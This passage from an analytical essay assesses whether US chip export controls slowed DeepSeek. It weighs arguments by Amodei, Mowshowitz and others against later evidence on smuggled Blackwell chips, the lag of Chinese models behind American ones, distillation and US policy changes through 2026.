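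Ball had been sceptical of the controls from the start, yet he denied that R1 showed them failing. His verdict carries more weight than the same verdict from a supporter, because he had no past support for the policy to defend. In his article of 28 January, he argued that the controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from building a model that reached a particular score. R1's training method consisted of a few ideas and some code, and no government can stop foreign researchers from having ideas. He thought the controls could instead deny China the computing power to run AI for millions or billions of people, which is where the economic and military benefits come from. He still worried that the diffusion rule might drive countries such as Malaysia towards Chinese chips.

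Amodei defined success in a similar way. He believed the controls were meant to keep millions of chips out of China, not a few tens of thousands. Rhodium Group, in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), inferred that the diffusion rule had the related aim of concentrating the training of large models in the United States and among trusted partners.

Ball and Amodei both set a lower bar for the controls than the officials who wrote the first rules. Those officials expected China to be stuck with a chip from 2017, but it could buy one nearly as good as the best. By their own standard the 2022 rules failed, and the government rewrote them a year later. In his testimony, Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China, but rejected the claim that DeepSeek had proved large numbers of advanced chips unnecessary. His CSIS report adds that controls can at best slow and disrupt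 China's efforts. They can succeed only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and Huawei and SMIC don't come up with a good alternative to Nvidia. Allen's position fits the evidence of early 2025 best, because he separates the badly drafted first version from the policy of restricting chips.

Judging whether the controls slowed DeepSeek also requires knowing what it would have built without them. Allen thought it entirely possible that China would already have been ahead. Before the controls, he wrote, its leading companies were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones. By March 2025 the largest AI cluster in the world, at the American company xAI, had 200,000 H100s, about a hundred times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Allen's suggestion is hard to test because Chinese companies would still have had to compete with American buyers for scarce chips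 without the controls. On Amodei's figures, DeepSeek would have reached the same point less than a year sooner with equal access to chips.

Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek was evidence that the controls were working. If the evidence is the quality of DeepSeek's models, this cannot be right. Supporters would surely have taken poor Chinese models as a sign of success too, and opposite results cannot both make the same claim more likely. Let W mean that the controls work. The rules of probability require that

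P(W) = P(W | strong model) × P(strong model) + P(W | weak model) × P(weak model).

Your confidence beforehand is therefore a weighted average of the two levels it could move to afterwards. If a weak model would raise it, a strong one must lower it. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that the controls work, and that the chance of a strong Chinese model is 30% if they do and 60% if they don't. When a strong model appears, your confidence should fall to 43%. A weak model would have raised it to 72%. These numbers are invented, but a strong model should lower your confidence whenever you think one is less likely if the controls work.

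Amodei had a better argument, based on DeepSeek's chips. The company reportedly owned H800s from before the ban, H20s that were still legal, and some H100s that were probably smuggled. With free access it would have bought only the best chips, so the mixture suggests that the controls had some effect. This argument depends on an unconfirmed report of what DeepSeek owned, but a report of different chips could have counted against the controls.

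Mowshowitz's argument from December also still holds, because it concerns whether the controls are worth having. The existence of a very capable Chinese lab suggests that the controls have done less than people hoped, but it also makes each additional chip that lab gets more dangerous. Someone can therefore conclude that the controls have worked less well than they thought and still want them enforced more strictly.

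Some results would count against the controls by their supporters' own standards. Chinese companies might obtain nearly as many leading chips as American companies, or serve as many users. The gap between the best American and Chinese models might not widen in 2025 and 2026, when Hammond expected the controls to take effect. The controls might also increase demand for Huawei's chips so much that Huawei becomes a serious rival to Nvidia sooner than it otherwise would.

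### Where Mowshowitz parts from Amodei

Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, both China and America would have such systems, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it could not, only America and its allies would have them, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei therefore considered well-enforced export controls the most important factor in which of these outcomes occurred.

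Mowshowitz supported the controls but not this reason for them. He was alarmed by the prospect of a race in which America uses AI to improve AI and so gains a decisive advantage over China. He quoted Nathan Labenz, who counted 24 uses of the word "control" in the essay, all about exports, and found no mention of safety or the difficulty of controlling powerful AI. Mowshowitz also doubted that the world would divide neatly into American and Chinese sides. Several American companies might compete with one another, and it was not obvious that their government would direct them.

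Mowshowitz warned against both repealing the export controls and racing China. Repeal would give away what he considered America's best advantage over China. A race would use up that advantage, because companies in a hurry would skip the work needed to keep their AI systems under human control. Amodei hoped the lead would let America and its allies win, but Mowshowitz did not think anyone would win if the leading system escaped control. He preferred negotiation, and took it as a good sign that DeepSeek had signed a non-binding Chinese commitment on AI safety.

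Mowshowitz conceded that the American lead had shrunk and that following is much easier than leading. American companies could respond by scaling up further, or by keeping their best models to themselves so that nobody could copy them. If followers can catch up this cheaply, any strategy that depends on a lasting American lead is fragile. Amodei's strategy needs a lead long enough to become permanent. Mowshowitz's needs only enough time to reach an agreement, but it also needs China's cooperation, and he said little about whether the chip controls would make that harder to get.

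## What did later evidence show about DeepSeek's chips and the controls?

In January 2025 nobody outside DeepSeek could say how many chips it had, and both sides were arguing from guesses. Later evidence mostly supports what Mowshowitz believed about V3. But it also suggests that DeepSeek trained its next major model, V4, on chips that the controls should have stopped it from getting.

### Counting DeepSeek's chips

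A few days after Alexandr Wang claimed without support that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published a more careful estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025). It also put the total at about 50,000 chips, but counted Nvidia's whole Hopper generation: roughly 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, some of them still on order. SemiAnalysis presented these figures as its own estimates and published no purchase records.

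An H20 does arithmetic at only about 15% of the speed of an H100, so in H100 terms DeepSeek's chips came to 10,000 + 10,000 + 0.15 × 30,000, or 24,500, about half of what Wang claimed. If the major American companies had two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, as Amodei guessed, and theirs were mostly H100s, they could do four to six times as much arithmetic. On Amodei's illustrative scale, that is worth 12 to 16 points instead of 6 to 10, and DeepSeek would have needed 12 to 16 months to make up the difference. If SemiAnalysis was right, the shortage was closer to Mowshowitz's description than to Amodei's.

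In April 2025, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party put DeepSeek's total at 60,000 Nvidia chips in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee's figure is not independent evidence because it relied on SemiAnalysis, whose count reaches 60,000 when it includes DeepSeek's 10,000 older A100s.

Nvidia disputed the claim about H100s, telling Reuters in June 2025 that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but a critic later gave its account some support. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, cited records showing that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s for R1. Moolenaar was accusing Nvidia of helping a Chinese rival, so he had no reason to make DeepSeek's chips look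 more legal than they were. The letter does not show what other chips DeepSeek owned.

### Why there was no R2

On 27 January 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that he fully expected DeepSeek to release a V4 and an R2 that year, both far better than the models they replaced. DeepSeek released neither in 2025. It updated R1 in May and released V3.1 in August. V3.1 could answer with or without a long chain of thought, so there was less need for a separate R2.

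Chips contributed to the delay, though not only because of American policy. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, in *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips*, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. The attempt ran into persistent technical problems, even with Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. If the report's unnamed sources were right, Beijing's push for self-reliance delayed DeepSeek by several months. But Beijing would have had less reason to push if Chinese companies could have counted on buying American chips.

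In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the technical paper on DeepSeek's next update, reported that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. DeepSeek planned to close the gap with more pre-training. This is stronger evidence than Liang's 2024 complaint because it connects a shortage of compute to a particular weakness, one that V3 had also shown a year earlier. Better methods had meanwhile greatly improved DeepSeek's models in mathematics, where a variant of V3.2 reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such methods help less with factual knowledge, because a model has to encounter facts in its training data and have the capacity to store them.

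In *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment* (2025), Mowshowitz noted how few people had tried the August model. He called the December model very cheap and good for an open model, but not at the frontier.

### The chips behind V4

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes in April 2026. According to Nvidia, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. V4-Pro is more than twice the size of V3, and training it took a lot of computing power.

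Reports that this power came from banned chips began before the release. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people who said that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwells, the generation after Hopper, which Nvidia may not sell to China. They said smugglers installed the chips in countries where they were legal, then took the servers apart and shipped the pieces to China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the chips left only after server companies had inspected the installations. DeepSeek did not respond. According to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that the idea "seems far-fetched".

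Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported a similar accusation two months later from a senior Trump administration official, who said that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips, but expected the company to remove technical traces of the chips before releasing the model. This time Nvidia declined to comment.

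DeepSeek's models apparently retain traces of the chips the company used. In November 2026 Will DePue published an analysis of the models' parameters, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Before training begins, software fills a new model with random numbers, which depend on a starting number called a seed and on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes these numbers but does not erase them completely, so DePue could search for the combination of seed and hardware that best matched what remained. V3 matched Hopper chips, V4-Flash matched Blackwells with 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched Blackwells with 152.

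Some of the roughly six trillion possible combinations will match by accident. DePue expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result is above what random variation would produce. The strongest evidence for each of the six Chinese models that appeared to use Blackwell chips was at least 49 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Some specially configured AMD chips could leave the same pattern, but DePue ruled them out for V4-Flash and thought them very unlikely for V4-Pro.

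The test identifies the type of chip a developer used to create the starting values. DeepSeek presumably then trained on the same hardware, though the test can't prove it. The test also can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it doesn't settle the old argument about V3. More importantly, it can't show where the Blackwells were. DeepSeek could have used smuggled chips in China or rented chips in another country, and until November 2026 renting was often legal. The investor Stephen Wu told China Money Network that the controls restrict where a chip goes, not who uses it. American officials also worried that Chinese companies had bought Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries, and the government had issued guidance to stop this, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026).

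DePue estimated that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, though his full range is 750 to 6,000. This is consistent with The Information's report of several thousand chips. So three kinds of evidence now point to Blackwells, although two depend on anonymous sources. V4 is therefore poor evidence that a company can keep up without advanced chips. It better supports Villasenor's warning at Brookings that Chinese companies would smuggle or rent chips. And 2,500 chips is so few that no realistic enforcement could be sure of catching them all.

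DeepSeek did use V4 to help a Chinese supplier. It gave Huawei access to the model several weeks before release so that Huawei could prepare its software, and did not offer Nvidia or AMD the same chance. Ben Bajarin, an analyst quoted in The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, thought this was probably part of a government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China. Huawei was preparing to run V4, which is easier to move to a new chip than training. Chinese chips are in short supply even for running models. By November 2026 DeepSeek was among the buyers waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*.

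### How far behind are Chinese models?

Samuel Hammond had expected the controls to open a real gap between American and Chinese models in 2025 and 2026. Most measures of that gap compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a fair substitute for comparing the two countries' models because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open model's lag as the time from the first day a public closed model reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. R1 was 130 days behind o1-preview. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was 95 days behind, and its successor K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The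 best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

DeepSeek's position also improved. On a related index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3 at 9.8 months behind the closed models and V4-Pro at 2.2 months.

Other tests give less favourable results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. For hacking skills, the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure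 is probably more accurate. The same analysis found that the gap had been smallest around R1's release.

A US government evaluation also found DeepSeek's models behind American ones. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with several American models. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The department runs the export controls, so it was hardly neutral, but its result is consistent with the private benchmarks.

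Together, these measures suggest that the gap widened somewhat after R1 and narrowed again in 2026. It did not open up as Hammond expected. But his prediction assumed that the controls would keep new chips away from Chinese developers, and both V4 and Kimi K3 match Blackwells. A Chinese company that kept to older hardware would be a better test. The newest models DePue could read from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, all matched Hopper, and its GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the index that put V4-Pro 2.2 months behind. This is awkward for supporters of the controls because it suggests that a company can stay within a few months of the leaders, at least on public tests, using a generation of chips that Nvidia has replaced.

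### Distillation

American officials attribute the small gap between American and Chinese models largely to distillation. If they are right, a strong Chinese model is weaker evidence of how much compute its developer needed, because an American company has already done part of the work.

OpenAI's January 2025 accusation against DeepSeek had support in Washington. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" for it, and Howard Lutnick, soon to become commerce secretary, accused DeepSeek of theft. Mowshowitz found the complaint funny, given how AI companies collect their own training data. He thought DeepSeek had probably broken OpenAI's terms of service but that nobody could prevent this. When the investor Vinod Khosla pointed out that R1 made the same mistakes as o1, Mowshowitz replied that similar models trained by similar methods naturally would. He wrote that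 V3 was the more impressive result and was "definitely not distillation at all".

That was too confident. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. But they acknowledged that V3's training text came from the web and included answers written by AI models. So V3 had learned a little from its rivals by accident, which is far from what OpenAI alleged. Mowshowitz's judgement about R1 has held up reasonably well, since other groups soon got DeepSeek's published training method to work.

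The accusations made in 2026 are more specific. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of those exchanges. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

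The 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted could not have replaced pre-training, which uses most of the chips. If each ran to 6,100 tokens, the average length of a mathematics example in R1's training data, they would total about 0.9 billion tokens. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, more than 16,000 times as many. The exchanges could still have helped with post-training, where a few thousand good examples had been enough to start R1's training. Anthropic could count only exchanges with its own models, and only those it detected.

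Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that one unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Chinese officials had defended it in talks that July as a standard technique. The evidence better supports the view that distillation is only one factor, because companies that could reach the frontier by copying alone would not need thousands of Blackwells. But distillation helps explain how a company with few chips can follow closely, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's description of DeepSeek as a fast follower.

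### What Washington did with the controls

Mowshowitz had not expected Washington to drop the controls, and he was certain that Trump would not let China buy American chips just because it had built an impressive model. He looked right at first, because in April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, which effectively stopped sales.

In May, however, the Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule before companies had to comply. Mowshowitz had expected the rule to survive. In July the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Lutnick said America wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to its technology. Mowshowitz had rejected this argument about Huawei's software in January, and it had little to do with DeepSeek's training costs.

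In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, which the government had banned from sale to China in 2022, and has more memory. It is more than six times as fast as the H20. The government kept its ban on Blackwell chips. Mowshowitz called the H200 sales unwise and unpopular.

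Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Kok and colleagues reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences, and that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 of them waiting in Hong Kong. China's government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips instead, and it did more than Washington to keep this shipment out of the country.

Chinese companies had meanwhile been renting capacity in overseas data centres, which supplied roughly 30% of their AI computing power by one analyst's estimate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this capacity would grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that overseas data centres would need a licence to supply Chinese clients with significant computing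 power, and the rule took effect three days later.

Chinese companies reacted as if the rule would hurt. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot are in a weaker position because they own few data centres and may have to rent from their rivals. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. That estimate came from unnamed people, and a company in Moonshot's position might exaggerate. It is still the most concrete forecast of how a shortage of compute would affect a Chinese developer, though nobody can check it before 2027.

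The table compares what Mowshowitz wrote in January 2025 with what happened.

| What Mowshowitz wrote | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s | Nvidia's account and Moolenaar's records point to H800s; the test of V3's parameters can't tell them from H100s | Probably right |
| A shortage of chips would hold DeepSeek back, and it risked falling far behind | DeepSeek blamed limited compute for V3.2's weaker knowledge, but V4 came within months of the leaders, apparently with Blackwells | Right about the shortage; DeepSeek did not fall far behind |
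| V4 and R2 would appear in 2025 | V4 appeared in April 2026, and R2 did not appear in 2025 | Wrong |
| The diffusion rule would survive | The administration withdrew it in May 2025 | Wrong |
| Officials would not be so foolish as to drop the controls | They kept the ban on Blackwells, allowed sales of the H20 and H200, and later restricted overseas rental | Half right |
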